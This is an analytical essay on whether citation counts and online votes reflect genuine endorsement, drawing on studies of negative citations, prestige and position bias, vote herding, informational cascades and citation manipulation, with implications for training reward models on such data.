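*The incidence and role of negative citations in science* (Catalini, Lacetera and Oettl, 2015) examined 762,355 citations in 15,731 articles published in the *Journal of Immunology* between 1998 and 2007. Immunologists first read 15,000 of the citing sentences. They marked a citation as negative if the sentence reported a failure to reproduce a result, disagreed with it, or called it inconsistent with other results or with theory. One negative citation, for example, describes findings that "differ from those of Yan and colleagues". Catalini and colleagues then trained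 a simple statistical classifier on these labels to sort the remaining citations by their wording.

The classifier marked 18,304 citations, or 2.4%, as negative. They referred to 10,405 of the 146,891 cited papers, or 7.1%. Almost a third of the citing articles contained at least one, so negative citations weren't confined to a few authors. The immunologists had only two categories, and the second, "objective", covered everything from warm praise to a bare mention, so the other 97.6% of citations weren't necessarily favourable.

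Papers that drew a negative citation typically had more citations than papers that never did. Catalini and colleagues attribute this to attention, since scientists scrutinise the work they notice. But part of the difference is arithmetic, because each additional citation is another chance of a negative one. If every citation had the same 2.4% chance of being negative, a paper with 10 citations would have a 22% chance of receiving at least one, and a paper with 100 would have a 91% chance. The finding therefore doesn't show that highly cited papers receive a larger share of negative citations, which is what would distort a ranking.

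Disputed papers lost few citations. Catalini and colleagues matched 7,741 of them with undisputed papers of the same age and with similar citation records. The two groups were cited at much the same rate until eight or more years after the first negative citation, when the disputed papers fell slightly behind. Perhaps the criticism refined the original finding and so kept it useful, or perhaps few people noticed the criticism, because a correction appears in a different paper that readers of the original may not see.

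Critics tended to work in the same discipline as their targets and to share co-authors with them, but they were less likely to work nearby. Catalini and colleagues suggest that criticising a local colleague in print has social consequences, and that people may do it in conversation instead. Authors can also keep disagreement out of their reference lists by omitting papers that contradict their case.

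### Why the estimates differ

A much larger search found much less disagreement. In *Investigating disagreement in the scientific literature*, Lamers, Boyack and colleagues (2021) searched 145 million citing sentences from Elsevier journals for words such as "controversy", "contradict" and "refute", alone or close to words such as "results" or "theory". Two team members read about 50 matching sentences for each of 65 search queries, and the team kept only the 23 queries for which both readers accepted at least 80% of the sentences as real disagreement. These queries matched 0.31% of all citing sentences.

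The strict threshold explains much of the gap. It excluded every query built on "differ", the word that matched the most sentences (two million), so the search would probably have missed the immunologists' example about Yan. In another respect, Lamers and colleagues used a broader definition, because they included sentences that report a controversy without taking a side.

Papers on language processing, the branch of computer science that produced today's chatbots, are at the other extreme. *Citing Less Critically* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1,746 papers from three of the field's 2025 conferences. An AI model classed 21% of the citations as supporting, 19% as contrasting and 60% as mere mentions. A citation classed as contrasting may dispute a finding, but it may also name a competing method or a baseline, an older system that the new one is supposed to beat. One sentence classed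 as contrasting credits a group of methods with "greater efficiency", and their limitations appear only in the next sentence.

The AI model also applied the label too often. When Liu and colleagues asked three people to label 90 of the sentences, the majority rejected about a third of the model's contrasting labels.

Ding, Rodríguez Méndez and Omran (2026), in *Reading Between the Citations*, counted criticism and comparison separately. They studied 127 papers from another branch of computing, object recognition in three-dimensional scans. A language model extracted 8,260 claims about cited works from these papers. It labelled 723 as critiques and 2,489 as benchmarks, meaning comparisons with a competing method.

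| Literature | What the researchers counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Elsevier journals, mathematics and computer science | Wording that reliably signals disagreement | 0.06% |
| Elsevier journals, all fields | Wording that reliably signals disagreement | 0.31% |
| *PLOS ONE*, mathematics (2,860 citations read by hand) | Disputes and inconsistent results | 1.7% |
| *Journal of Immunology* | Disputes and inconsistent results | 2.4% |
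| Three-dimensional scans | Critiques | 8.8% |
| Language processing | Disputes, conflicting results and rival methods | 19% |

Language processing is part of computer science, so the top and bottom rows describe overlapping fields, yet their figures differ by a factor of about 300. The difference comes mostly from what each team counted and how it searched, rather than from how often the researchers disagree.

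Researchers who report that their system beats an older one by two points accept that the older system works and treat it as the standard to beat, so "disagree" is a poor word for such citations when the question is endorsement. Outright disputes seem to be at most a few per cent of citations in the natural sciences, and probably more where scholars argue over interpretations. Lamers and colleagues found ten times as much disagreement in the social sciences and humanities (0.61%) as in mathematics and computer science. Some of that difference is an artefact, since political scientists write about debates and conflicts that aren't their own. Differences between fields also matter less to developers who, like Tong and colleagues, pair papers from the same field.

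### When disputes would reverse a preference pair

Developers who train on citation counts need to know whether negative citations would change which paper in a pair comes out ahead. Take the case least favourable to the count, in which paper A has k times as many citations as paper B, a share f of A's citations is negative, and none of B's are. One correction deletes the negative citations. The other also subtracts them, so that each counts as minus one. B overtakes A under the following conditions:

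- deleting: k(1 − f) < 1, so f > 1 − 1/k
- subtracting: k(1 − 2f) < 1, so f > (1 − 1/k) / 2

If paper A has 200 citations and paper B has 100, deleting negative citations from the counts can reverse their order only if more than 100 of A's citations are negative. Subtracting negative citations from positive ones can reverse it only if more than 50 of A's are negative.

| A's citations compared with B's | Negative share of A needed if deleted | Negative share of A needed if subtracted |
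|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times | over 9% | over 5% |
| 1.5 times | over 33% | over 17% |
| 2 times | over 50% | over 25% |
| 5 times | over 80% | over 40% |

If 2.4% of A's citations are negative, the immunologists' average, deleting them could reverse a lead over B of up to about 2.5%, and subtracting them could reverse a lead of up to about 5%. Even if 19% were negative, the limits would be 23% and 61%. These limits are lower when B has negative citations too. Tong and colleagues also require a significant gap in citations, which removes most of the pairs that negative citations could reverse.

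The best-known exception is a 1998 article by Andrew Wakefield and colleagues in *The Lancet*, which purported to show a link between autism and the vaccine against measles, mumps and rubella. Ten of the authors withdrew that interpretation in 2004, and the journal retracted the whole article in 2010 because it contained false claims. Suelzer, Deal and colleagues (2019), in *Assessment of Citations of the Retracted Article by Wakefield et al*, read 1,153 works that cite it. They classed 838 (72.7%) as negative and 94 (8.2%) as affirmative, and Wakefield was an author of 15 of the 94.

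In April 2019 the article was the ninth most cited of more than 57,600 works on autism in the database Web of Science. If it were paired with a sound autism paper that had 600 undisputed citations, a label based on citation counts would rank Wakefield's article higher. Leaving out the negative citations would reduce its count to 315, and counting each of them as minus one would reduce it to −523. One such pair among hundreds of thousands would hardly affect a reward model, but the article would appear near the top of a list of the literature sorted by citations.

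### The neutral majority

Most citations that aren't negative are neutral, and removing the neutral ones can change the order of two papers much more easily than removing the negative ones. Suppose paper A has 200 citations, of which 20 are supporting, 4 are negative and the rest are neutral, while paper B has 100, of which 30 are supporting, 1 is negative and the rest are neutral. Removing only the negative citations leaves A ahead by 196 to 99. Removing the neutral ones as well puts B ahead by 30 to 20.

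If A has twice as many citations as B, B still has more supporting citations whenever its share of them is more than twice A's. In language processing, where the average share is 21%, shares of 14% for A and 30% for B would be enough. That is a far smaller departure from the average than a paper with half its citations negative.

However, a developer can't simply discard the neutral citations, because scientists who accept a result usually just use it, as many of those citing John O'Keefe did. Others cite a paper because it belongs to the topic, though it had little influence on their own work, and their citations can be worded in much the same way.

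The supporting label is also ambiguous. Liu and colleagues apply it when the cited work supplies evidence, methods or findings in line with the citing paper's claims or approach. The label therefore describes how the work helped the citing authors, who may have needed only one of its results.

### Findings that fail without anyone saying so

Authors often cite discredited findings neutrally or favourably, which makes such citations weaker evidence. Bar-Ilan and Halevi (2017), in *Post retraction citations in context*, classified 238 works that cited articles after their retraction, and found the vast majority did so positively, even where the reason for the retraction was fabricated data. *Citations of microRNA Biomarker Articles That Were Retracted*, a systematic review of work on molecules that may signal disease, covered 792 retracted articles that had citations. After the retraction,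 78% of them were still cited, and 30% of them were cited more often than before. The Wakefield article is unusual because almost everyone in the field knew what was wrong with it.

Retraction is rare, but many published findings don't hold up when other researchers repeat the study. *The Quantification of Replicability* (2026) describes a recent project that retested 274 claims from the social and behavioural sciences. Only 151 (55.1%) produced a statistically significant result in the original direction.

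*Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones* (Serra-Garcia and Gneezy, 2021) compared the citation counts of 80 papers that earlier projects had tried to replicate, drawn from psychology, economics, and the general journals *Nature* and *Science*. By the end of 2019, the papers that failed to replicate had on average 153 more citations than those that replicated, or about 16 more a year. The gap didn't narrow significantly after the failures became public. In a large sample of later citations to the failed papers, only 12% acknowledged the failure, so excluding those would leave most of the new citations in the count.

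The statistician Andrew Gelman pointed out in a 2024 blog post, also called *nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones*, that the press release for the finding had turned a difference of 153 citations into "153 times more". He also agreed with a correspondent, Carol Ting, that researchers shouldn't use a single significance threshold to sort papers into replicable and nonreplicable, since a repeat study can narrowly miss the threshold and still leave the original claim plausible. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy had also used a measure without a threshold, the size of the effect in the repeat study relative to the original. Papers whose effects replicated at full size had about 85 fewer citations than papers whose effects disappeared, but the difference was only marginally significant.

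Other researchers have not found the same pattern. Stephan Lewandowsky and Klaus Oberauer concluded in *Low replicability can support robust and efficient science* (2020) that citations don't predict whether a psychological finding will replicate. In two further analyses of the psychology papers, those that replicated had slightly more citations, but the difference could easily have been due to chance.

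Clark, Connor and Isch (2023), in *Failing to replicate predicts citation declines in psychology*, took 228 papers that had failed to replicate and compared each one's citations after the failure with what its earlier record would predict. The average fell from about 24 citations a year to 21, a drop of 14%, and the decline grew with time. Other criticism of the papers may have caused some of it. The study compared these papers only with their own past, so the 14% drop doesn't rule out a large gap in citations between papers that failed to replicate and papers that replicated.

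So psychologists do seem to correct course, but slowly and only in part. It is unsettled whether failed findings start out with more citations, but none of these studies found that sound findings attract many more. A commenter on Gelman's post suggested that sound findings might attract fewer because surprising results draw more attention and are also more likely to be flukes. A reward model trained on citation counts might learn to score surprising claims higher.

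### Labelling each citation

The obvious fix is to record the stance of every citation and train on that. Ding and colleagues built a collection of claims, which they call a typed claim network, for this kind of purpose, though they used it to search and summarise a literature and did not train a reward model. When one paper cites another, their software gathers every paragraph where the citing paper discusses the cited one. A language model then writes out the claim and gives it one or more of four labels: critique, adoption, benchmark or neutral. It separately records whether the tone is positive, negative or neutral.

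Ding and colleagues use these labels to score a paper's reception. They subtract critiques from adoptions and divide by the total number of claims about the paper. A paper with 12 adoptions and 4 critiques among 40 claims scores 0.2. A developer could build preference pairs from these scores instead of raw citation counts.

The model's labels look accurate on the paper's own data. Ding, the first author, labelled 150 passages by hand, and the model's labels matched hers exactly for 85% of them. Its F1 score, which penalises both missed and false labels, averaged 0.892 out of 1 across the four labels. But Ding was the only annotator and followed the same instructions as the model. On SciCite, an established collection of labelled sentences from biomedicine and language processing, the model matched the human labels only about 70% of the time. That test was harder because it used single sentences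 and a different set of categories, but a developer working across all of science would face new fields and new styles of writing.

The model's mistakes also tend to make citations seem more positive than they are. Of 48 passages that it marked as positive in tone, Ding agreed on 30 and considered 16 neutral. Over millions of citations, this bias would favour papers that authors mention in a friendly but noncommittal way.

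Cost is a smaller obstacle than access. Building the network and generating six summary reports cost about 20 yuan. At the same rate, processing the 2.1 million papers that Tong and colleagues drew on would cost about 330,000 yuan, or roughly $50,000. Stance labels require the full text of the citing papers, and publishers own much of it. Lamers and colleagues, for instance, could release the sentences their queries found but not the articles they searched.

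Even with perfect labels, a developer would still have to decide how criticism should count. Ding and colleagues ranked papers on one family of scan-recognition methods by how widely they had been adopted in influential work, and then by how many critiques they drew. Four of the top five papers were the same on both lists. Researchers adopt a method and also criticize it, sometimes in the same paragraph, so subtracting critiques from adoptions gives a founding paper about the same score as one that nobody has adopted or criticized.

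### Citations that language models write

Stance labels also assume that the author chose the stance. Researchers increasingly let language models draft literature reviews and suggest references, and Liu and colleagues tested how this affects the citations. They removed each citing sentence from the 1,746 conference papers and asked six models, released in 2024 and 2025, to fill the gap with a new sentence and real references. Each model saw the paper's title, the section heading, the sentences before and after the gap, and the number of works to cite.

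Between 10.7% and 17.2% of citations in the models' sentences were contrasting, compared with 19% in the originals. When the human sentence was contrasting, the model's replacement was also contrasting only 35% to 51% of the time, and it was supporting 13% to 31% of the time. Supporting sentences became contrasting in 4% to 8% of cases. One paper had cited evidence that language models fail at a practical form of theory of mind, the ability to work out what others think. In its place, GPT-5.1 cited a different paper and wrote that language models can show such an ability.

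Liu and colleagues had people judge a sample of GPT-5.1's sentences alongside the originals, because an AI judge might read AI prose as friendlier. The people saw the same shift. Contrasting citations fell from 26% in the originals to 18% in GPT-5.1's sentences, while supporting ones rose from 37% to 55%. Access to web search made almost no difference to GPT-5.1's tone.

The models also favoured works that already had many citations, up to about 4.5 times as many as the works humans chose for the same purpose. The excess was largest for supporting citations and smallest for contrasting ones, where two models picked less-cited papers than humans did. Some of the excess may arise because famous papers are easier to recall correctly and the comparison included only references to real papers. Between 18% and 60% of the models' references matched no database record, and in a sample from two models,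 most of the unmatched ones were invented.

The models were less partial than people in one respect. Human authors cited themselves or direct collaborators in 7% to 10% of cases, most often when citing in support. The models did this less than 2% of the time, whatever the stance.

The experiment used gaps in finished papers, so it doesn't measure how much published citations have changed. An author with a criticism would normally tell the model, whereas these models had only two neighbouring sentences to work from. Newer models may do better. But an author in a hurry may well ask for "some references on this topic" and accept what comes back. The citation then raises the count of a paper the author may not have read, and a stance label on it would reflect the model's wording.

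## Prestige and copied approval

Like language models, people favour works that already have many citations. To the extent that they do, assumption 3 fails, because it requires that people would have cited or voted the same way without knowing who wrote an item or how many others had approved of it. Comparing famous papers with obscure ones can't test this, because famous scientists may write better papers. Researchers have to keep the work the same and change only its status.

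In 1968 Merton argued that eminent scientists get more credit than unknown ones for comparable work. He called this the Matthew effect, after a verse in the Gospel of Matthew that says those who have will be given more. It is part of a wider process called cumulative advantage, in which an early gain makes the next one easier. A scientist who wins recognition also attracts money and good students, which can make her later papers better. The citations she gets because those papers are better reflect the quality of her work, so only the extra credit for work of the same quality is a status effect.

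### Famous names

Azoulay, Stuart and Wang (2012), in *Matthew*, separated the effect of an author's prestige from the quality of the paper by looking at papers that were already in print when their authors became more eminent. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, an American foundation, appoints leading biomedical scientists as investigators, which brings them prestige and a large budget. Azoulay and colleagues took 3,636 papers that these scientists had published before their appointments between 1984 and 2003. They matched each one with a paper from the same journal and year, written by a winner of an early-career prize, that had gathered citations at nearly the same rate. An appointment can't improve a paper that is already published, so any gap that opened afterwards came from the author's new standing.

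Citations to the investigators' papers rose 12% above the expected level, according to MIT News. Most of the effect came from papers published the year before the appointment, which gained about 24 extra citations over ten years, compared with an average total of 68 for the matched papers. Older papers gained little or nothing. The gain was about twice as large for papers in less prestigious journals, and also larger for papers on new topics and for scientists who had been less eminent. Readers seem to rely on an author's standing mainly when they have little other evidence of a paper's quality.

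A 12% rise could reverse a preference pair only if the other paper would otherwise have led by less than 12%. But the comparison group had also won prizes, so Azoulay and colleagues measured the effect of going from eminent to more eminent. The effect of going from unknown to famous could be much larger.

Huber, Inoua and colleagues (2022), in *Nobel and novice*, tested that larger step in peer review. Two of them, Vernon Smith and Sabiou Inoua, had written a finance paper. Smith won the Nobel memorial prize in economics in 2002 and had about 54,000 citations, while Inoua was an early-career researcher with 42. A journal editor invited 3,299 researchers to review the paper, and 534 sent in reports. The cleanest comparison uses the 313 reviewers whose invitation named no author, so the name could not affect who agreed to review. Each then saw a manuscript that named Smith, Inoua or neither.

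| Name on the manuscript | Reject | Major revision | Minor revision or accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inoua | 65% | 25% | 10% |
| None | 48% | 28% | 24% |
| Smith | 23% | 19% | 59% |

Reviewers who saw Smith's name also agreed more strongly that the data supported the conclusions, although the data and conclusions were the same. They had no obvious reason to flatter him, since he would never learn who they were. Huber and colleagues think the reviewers knew Smith's earlier work and assumed this paper was good too. The experiment used one manuscript and one laureate, so the size of the effect may not carry over to other papers. Still, these reviewers had agreed to assess the whole manuscript, which is more than most people do before citing or upvoting something.

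Weaker signs of status, such as a good university, probably influence readers less than a name they recognise. Nielsen, Baker and colleagues (2021), in *Weak evidence of country- and institution-related status bias*, asked 4,147 scientists in six disciplines to rate abstracts, and varied the standing of the author's country and university. They found only weak evidence that either mattered. But *The present and future of peer review*, a review of the evidence, describes a computing conference where reviewers who could see names and affiliations were more likely to recommend papers from famous authors, top universities and top companies.

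### First in the list

Readers can also favour a paper because of its position in a list. Each weekday, arXiv announces its new papers in roughly the order they arrived. Haque and Ginsparg (2009) studied 23,165 astrophysics papers announced from 2002 to 2004. There were about 30 a day, and only the first two fitted on a screen. Papers in first place later had a median citation count 83% higher than papers further down.

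Some of this arose because many authors submitted just after the daily deadline to reach the top of the next list, and they tended to do so with papers that would have done well anyway. Haque and Ginsparg therefore looked separately at papers that had arrived later in the day and reached first place by accident. Although each list lasted only one day, these papers' median citation count over several years was still 44% higher. There were only 147 such papers, but two branches of particle physics showed the same pattern, with gains of 38% and 71%.

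Haque and Ginsparg (2010) followed up on the two particle physics branches in *Last but not Least* and found that papers at the very end of the list also gained citations. Perhaps readers skim the middle and pay attention again as they near the end.

Economists had a similar list that authors couldn't manipulate. The National Bureau of Economic Research emails a list of its new working papers to more than 23,000 subscribers every week, and for years the order depended on unpredictable administrative delays. Feenberg, Ganguli and colleagues (2017) found in *It's Good to Be First* that the paper at the top got 27% more citations and about 30% more downloads. The bureau has randomised the order since September 2015.

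Timing may matter too, though the evidence is weaker. Sharma and Desai (2026) examined 37,173 astronomy papers from six journals and found that those submitted to arXiv at a weekend had median citation counts 12% to 26% lower. The gap was statistically significant in five of the journals. Weekend papers all appear in Monday's long list, where each gets less attention, but people who submit at weekends may also differ from those who don't.

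Position in these lists is unrelated to merit or prestige, so the errors it causes mostly cancel out over many preference pairs. The lists still show how long a moment's extra attention can affect a count. Many websites sort by votes, and Google Scholar's search results tend to favour highly cited papers, so the extra attention there goes to items that are already ahead.

### One vote at the start

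Votes are easier to study than citations because researchers can add them at random. Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013), in *Social influence bias*, did this for five months on a news site similar to Reddit. They left 95,290 of 101,281 comments alone and gave each of the others one upvote or one downvote as soon as it appeared. The artificial upvote made positive ratings 32% more likely and raised the final score by 25% on average.

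The artificial downvote made no clear difference in the end because some readers added downvotes and others upvoted to correct it, and the two reactions cancelled out, as Taylor (2013) explains in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*. The team also checked whether an early upvote attracted readers who were generous with votes. They found little sign of that, and concluded that at least part of the upvote's effect came from readers changing their opinion of the comment.

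A similar experiment on Reddit reproduced only some of this. Glenski and Weninger (2016), in *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments*, added random votes in a sample of 93,019 posts and 96,486 comments. An upvote raised the final scores of posts by 11% on average but had no clear effect on the average for comments. Readers didn't correct the downvotes, which lowered the scores of posts by 5% and of comments by 37%.

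One difference between the sites is that Reddit ranks by score, so an artificial downvote also pushed an item down the page, where fewer people would see it and vote it back up. The comment results are less reliable than the post results. Comments had an equal chance of getting an upvote, a downvote or neither, yet the three groups contained 35,704, 31,830 and 28,952 comments, a difference far too large to be chance. More comments may have dropped out of some groups than others. In both experiments, though, a single vote that reflected nobody's judgement changed the final scores of at least some items.

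Voters also respond to who wrote a comment. In an experiment on a social news site, described by Taylor (2014) in *New Working Paper*, researchers hid the commenter's identity from a random 5% of each comment's viewers. Some commenters regularly get more votes than others, for instance because they have a good reputation or vote for the people who vote for them. Taylor, Muchnik and colleagues (2023), in *Identity effects in social media*, estimated that seeing the name accounted for 28% to 61% of the differences in voting linked to such characteristics. The rest presumably reflects what the commenters wrote. Chand, Weiß and Gutzeit (2024), in *A Comment on Identity Effects in Social Media*, reanalysed the data and found generally stronger statistical evidence for the original claims.

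According to MIT Sloan, the same team found in simulations that a site could show users better content by including votes on anonymised posts in its rankings. Such votes would also suit a developer, because they satisfy the part of assumption 3 that concerns authors. An ordinary public total doesn't show which voters saw the author's name.

### Eight versions of one market

An early vote matters more if its effects build up. In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) tested how far they can build up by offering 48 songs by unknown bands to 14,341 people, mostly recruited from a website for teenagers. Participants could listen to songs, rate them and download the ones they wanted. Some saw only the names of the bands and songs. The researchers divided the others into eight "worlds", where they also saw how often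 earlier participants in the same world had downloaded each song. Every song started with zero downloads in each world.

In all eight worlds, popular songs were more popular, and unpopular songs less popular, than they were among people who chose independently. Different songs also succeeded in different worlds. Both effects were larger in a second experiment, which listed the songs in order of downloads instead of scattering them across a grid.

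Salganik and colleagues measured a song's quality by its popularity among the independent listeners. By that measure, the best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but the rest could have almost any level of success. *Social influence leads to the formation of diverse local trends* (Epstein, Groh and colleagues, 2021) replicated these findings with AI-generated pictures of hybrid animals.

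Citation databases and forum archives record only one of the ways history could have gone. If science were rerun from 1990, the most important papers would probably still be well cited and the worst still ignored. But many pairs of papers in between might swap ranks, which would reverse their labels in a developer's training data.

### Two equally good papers

A simple model shows how large a citation gap copying alone can produce. Papers A and B are equally good and start with one citation each. Each new author cites one of them, with probability equal to that paper's share of the citations so far.

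The first new citation is equally likely to go to either paper. If A gets it, A has two of the three citations and a 2/3 chance of getting the next one. After two new citations, A therefore has three citations with probability 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3. By symmetry, the other paper has three with probability 1/3, and the two papers are tied at two each with the remaining probability of 1/3.

The same thing happens at every later stage. Any particular sequence in which k of n new citations go to A has probability k!(n − k)!/(n + 1)!, whatever the order. There are n!/(k!(n − k)!) such sequences, so the probability that A gets exactly k is 1/(n + 1) for every k from 0 to n. In the long run, A's share of the citations is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1.

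One paper ends up with at least three times as many citations as the other if A's share is below 1/4 or above 3/4, which happens half the time. More generally, the chance that one paper has at least r times as many as the other is 2/(r + 1):

| Gap between the two papers | Chance if authors copy |
|---|---|
| At least 1.5 times | 80% |
| At least 2 times | 67% |
| At least 3 times | 50% |
| At least 9 times | 20% |

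If 100 authors had chosen by coin toss instead, a threefold gap would appear less than once in a million tries. A developer who keeps only pairs with a large gap, as Tong and colleagues do, will remove most differences due to chance but keep many of the gaps that copying produces. Each of those gaps would then count as a difference in merit in the preference data.

Copying also makes additional citations less informative. Suppose paper A is slightly better than paper B, so that authors favour it by 1.1 to 1 when the two have equal citation counts. If authors choose independently, A is ahead about 65% of the time after 100 citations between them and 93% of the time after 1,000. If authors also copy earlier choices, so that the odds of citing A are 1.1 times the ratio of A's count to B's, A is ahead about 59% of the time after 100 citations and only 65% after 1,000.

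Leads that come from fame don't average out over many pairs of papers, as lucky leads mostly do. If A and B are equally good, but A has a famous author and starts with three citations to B's one, A has an 87.5% chance (1 − (1/2)³) of getting more than half of their citations in the long run. Whether developers can remove this bias depends on which authors and institutions they compare.

Some papers become famous after decades of neglect, which would almost never happen under pure copying. *Why do some papers keep getting cited, and most don't?* (2026) describes a model by Sadamori Kojaku and colleagues that reproduces these "sleeping beauties". The model combines cumulative advantage with a paper's intrinsic quality and its closeness to what researchers are currently working on. When a field's interests shift, a forgotten paper can suddenly become relevant. An early lead therefore matters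 less over several decades than pure copying implies, but developers mostly have to work with papers younger than that.

### When copying is sensible

Defenders of these counts can reply that status is evidence of quality. Smith's 54,000 citations are a good reason to expect a competent paper from him, and nobody has time to read everything. The prize study supports this reply. Once Azoulay and colleagues matched papers closely, the author's new standing added only 12% to citations, so most of the citation gap between eminent and ordinary scientists must have other causes. Copying also helps readers, since someone who starts with the most cited papers will usually find better work than someone who picks at random.

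Following earlier citations can help each researcher choose a paper but make the total count less informative. In 1992 the economists Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch described this process as an informational cascade. Suppose that only one of two rival papers is sound, and that a researcher who reads both identifies it two times out of three. Researchers cite one paper each, in turn, and can see what earlier researchers cited. If the first two cite A and the third judges B to be sound, their two judgments outweigh hers. She sensibly cites A, and everyone after her is in the same position. If the first two disagree, their choices cancel out and the process starts again.

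Two researchers are both right with probability 4/9 and both wrong with probability 1/9, so the first pair to agree, and the crowd that copies them, will choose the sound paper 80% of the time. Each researcher alone would be right only 67% of the time, so copying is rational. But a hundred citations then contain no more evidence than two. If all hundred researchers had ignored one another, the majority would have been right more than 99.9% of the time. Salganik and colleagues consider the behaviour in their music market similar, but not identical, to cascades among people who choose between two options.

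Copying preserves information when people use a count to choose what to read and then judge it for themselves, but destroys information when the count also affects their judgment, as it did for the authors who rated little-cited papers lower after seeing their citation counts. An editor who wants to consider an author's reputation can do so once, at the end. If three reviewers have already factored it into their reviews, the editor counts it three times and may mistake it for three opinions of the manuscript.

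Errors in approval counts last longest where nobody can vote against them. On the site that Muchnik and colleagues studied, readers could correct an unfair downvote with upvotes. They could also downvote a comment with an undeserved lead, though on average they didn't do so enough to remove it. A scientist who thinks a paper has too many citations can't subtract one, and citing the paper to criticize it raises its count.

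Copied approval can still be endorsement. Most people who accept that smoking causes cancer have never read the studies and rely on those who have, but the belief is still their own. Similarly, if a researcher accepts a finding because respected colleagues do, her citation correctly records her view. A count of such citations can measure how widely a community holds a view, but it is much weaker evidence that the view is right, because far fewer people may have checked it than cited it.

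## Strategic citing and manipulated votes

Someone who cites a paper because respected colleagues accept it is still being sincere. Assumption 4 fails when people cite or vote to gain something, such as a referee's goodwill or a higher count. Strategic citing ranges from leaving out an awkward paper to paying a stranger for fifty references. The milder forms are far more common and much harder to detect.

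### A consensus built by omission

An author can strengthen a case by citing the papers that support it and leaving out those that don't, even if every citation is accurate. In *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, Greenberg (2009) traced how such omissions affected one belief about inclusion body myositis, a disease that damages muscle. Many researchers believed that patients' muscle fibres produce β amyloid, a protein known for its role in Alzheimer's disease, and that this protein injures the fibres. Greenberg searched the medical database PubMed for every English-language paper that addressed the belief up to October 2007. He found 242 and mapped the 675 citations attached to their statements about it.

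The key evidence came from ten papers with laboratory data. Four supported the belief, but all four came from one laboratory, two of them probably reported mostly the same data, and their methods couldn't reliably tell β amyloid from the larger protein it comes from. The other six weakened or contradicted the belief. In three of these, independent laboratories examined 35 patients in total and found no affected fibres in 28 of them and five or fewer in each of the other seven, although a typical biopsy contains thousands of fibres. Two more came from the same laboratory as the supportive papers and reported that related molecules also appear in other muscle diseases.

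The four supportive papers received 94% of the 214 citations to these ten papers, or about 50 each. The six critical papers received about two each. Authors didn't mention the critical data, and nobody published a rebuttal of them.

Review articles then multiplied the effect, because later authors cited them as support even though they contained no new data. Greenberg counted every chain of citations linking one paper to another and found that 95% passed through four reviews by a single research group. Between 1996 and 2007, the number of supportive citations grew sevenfold, to 636, while critical ones reached only 21.

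Some claims also became firmer as authors repeated them. One of the original papers suggested that β amyloid deposits "may represent early changes" in the disease, and a later paper cited it but stated as fact that the deposits come first. Three papers cited another study as confirmation of the belief, though it found no β amyloid in three of its five patients and only a few affected fibres in the other two.

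Some of this was careless at best. One research group never again cited a critical paper it had published, though it cited other data on β amyloid 104 times. But the overall pattern could have arisen without anyone lying. Authors who believe a claim tend to cite the papers that established it. Someone writing a review may think a few scattered negative reports unimportant and leave them out, and people who learn the subject from that review may never hear of them. Greenberg thinks many authors were unaware of the critical data. He suggests that the field was in an informational cascade, and that research funding gave people another reason to join it, since grant applicants need a strong hypothesis.

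To test the role of omission, he simulated a literature in which authors who cited supportive evidence also cited the contrary evidence available at the time. In the simulation, five of the six critical papers ranked among the most authoritative. He did not test whether the belief was true. A developer who labelled the stance of every citation in the real literature would have found that 636 of 675 supported the belief. The developer would have learned correctly what the field believed, but not that independent laboratories had found little or none of the protein.

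Other fields may show the same pattern. *Pulmonary Metastasectomy for Colorectal Cancer* describes it in research on removing bowel cancer that has spread to the lungs, where only two of 51 follow-up studies cited an article questioning the operation.

### Citing people who can help

Adding a reference for effect goes further than leaving one out. For *Authorship and citation manipulation in academic research* (2017), Fong and Wilhite emailed more than 110,000 US academics in 18 disciplines between 2010 and 2014 and received about 12,000 responses. They asked what respondents would do before submitting a paper to a journal known for demanding citations to itself. According to *Cite-seeing and Reviewing* (Stelmakh, Rastogi and colleagues, 2022), over 40% said they would probably add such citations even if the paper didn't need them. The question was hypothetical, so the answers measure willingness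 to pad references, not how many padded references are published.

Citing a reviewer's work seems to raise a submission's score slightly. Stelmakh and colleagues examined reviews at two computer science conferences, adjusting for paper quality and reviewer expertise. At one of them, reviewers scored a submission about 0.23 points higher on a five-point scale if it cited their work. One extra point from one reviewer moves a submission up the rankings by 11% on average, so the bias would move it up by about 2.5%. Authors at these conferences don't know who will review them, and reviewers may unknowingly favour papers that cite them.

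In *Are peer reviewers influenced by their work being cited?*, Barnett found no such advantage in first-round reviews at four journals. Those journals publish their reviews, which may discourage favouritism. The evidence that editors favour papers citing them is only correlational. *Quantifying the distribution of editorial power and manuscript decision bias* (2017) reports that editors at *PLOS ONE* tended to accept papers sooner if more of the references were to the editor's own research, but the editors are working scientists, and authors in their field would cite them anyway.

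Authors can also cite themselves. Self-citations made up 7.3% of the references in the survey by Teplitskiy and colleagues. Most are probably legitimate, since researchers build on their earlier work, but they don't reflect other people's judgement, which a citation count is supposed to measure. A developer can remove most of them by matching names, and if every paper had about the same share, leaving them in would hardly change the ranking. Extreme cases are the exception, and *Features and signals in precocious citation impact* mentions scientists who may even publish worthless documents just to raise their own citation counts.

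### Citations on demand

Editors and reviewers sometimes ask authors to add citations. Editors have a motive because people judge journals by their impact factor, the average number of citations to their recent articles. In a survey published in 2012, Wilhite and Fong counted a request as coercive only if the editor asked solely for citations to the editor's own journal, without saying that the manuscript lacked references or suggesting particular works or topics. *Coercive Self-Citation* (2012), a blog post about the survey, reports that respondents named 175 of the 832 journals examined, one of them 49 times. According to The Conversation's *Unethical journals tell academics to pad their papers with citations*, the editors usually targeted junior academics.

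The table compares that survey with Fong and Wilhite's later one and a small 2008 survey whose results Stelmakh and colleagues report.

| Who answered | Responses | What they reported |
|---|---|---|
| Academics in economics, sociology, psychology and business (2012) | 6,672 | About 20% had received a coercive request from an editor |
| Academics in 18 disciplines (2017) | About 12,000 | 14.1% had received one |
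| Researchers at a US environmental health institute (2008) | 220 | 22.7% had met a reviewer who asked for unnecessary references to the reviewer's own papers |

The 2017 survey reuses some of the earlier answers, so its lower figure suggests that the practice is less common in medicine and the natural sciences. Only about one in ten of those invited responded, and people with a grievance may have been more likely to respond. Authors also usually have to guess who their reviewers are.

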